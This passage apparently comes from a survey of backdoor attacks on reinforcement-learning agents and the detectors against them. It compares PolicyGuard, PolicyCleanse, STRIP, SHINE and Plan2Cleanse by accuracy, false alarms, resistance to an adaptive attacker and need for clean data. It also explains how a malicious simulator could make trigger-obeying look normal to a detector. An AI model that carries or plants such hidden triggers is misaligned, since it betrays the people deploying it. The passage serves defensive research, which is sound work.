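| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

*Average AUROC over three Atari games for TrojDRL and four robot contests for BACKDOORL.*

In the last two columns, the attacker hard-coded the switch between a clean policy and a failing one as an if-statement. A customer who can only send observations to a remote agent can't see that code. PolicyGuard works equally well here because it uses only the agent's behaviour.

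Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of clean steps in both games. For an agent that acts 15 times a second, that would mean more than one false alarm every second. PolicyGuard doesn't correct the agent's actions, so the defender has to decide what to do about each alarm. A car that stopped at every alarm would be useless, so a practical version would probably have to wait for several in a row. There may be time to wait, since the backdoored agents usually needed at least seven bad steps to fail in Atari games and ten in the robot contests.

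In two of the robot contests, the researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. The attacker failed to implant the backdoor at poisoning rates up to 40%. Above that, the agent's normal winning rate dropped and its uncertainty scores rose well above normal. This is encouraging, but it covers only one way of adapting the attack. PolicyGuard ran about 9% faster than SHINE and slightly slower than STRIP. Its accuracy fell sharply under strong random noise in the observations, which could be a problem for robots with poor sensors.

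### Which defences need clean data?

Most of these defences need a trustworthy source of normal behaviour:

| Defence | Needs the agent's weights? | Needs clean data or a clean environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Yes |
| Bharti and colleagues' filter | No | Yes |
| PolicyCleanse | Yes | Sources disagree |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes |
| SHINE | Yes | Sources disagree |
| Neuron-signal detector | Yes | Yes |
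| Plan2Cleanse | No | No, but needs a simulator |
| BehaviorGuard | No, but needs action probabilities | Yes |
| PolicyGuard | No | Yes |

*Plan2Cleanse* lists PolicyCleanse and SHINE as needing no clean data, whereas *PolicyGuard* states that both assume a clean environment. The two papers may be describing different requirements, since a defender can search for triggers without recorded clean data but still needs an environment to run the agent in.

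The difference matters to a victim of Daze, whose only simulator may be the malicious one. If that simulator keeps showing the trigger while the defender records "normal" behaviour, the detector may learn that obeying the trigger is normal. Plan2Cleanse would probably find nothing in that simulator, because it searches for falling rewards and an agent that obeys the trigger there comes to no harm. The defender would need a second simulator from an independent source, or enough test runs on real hardware to replace one.
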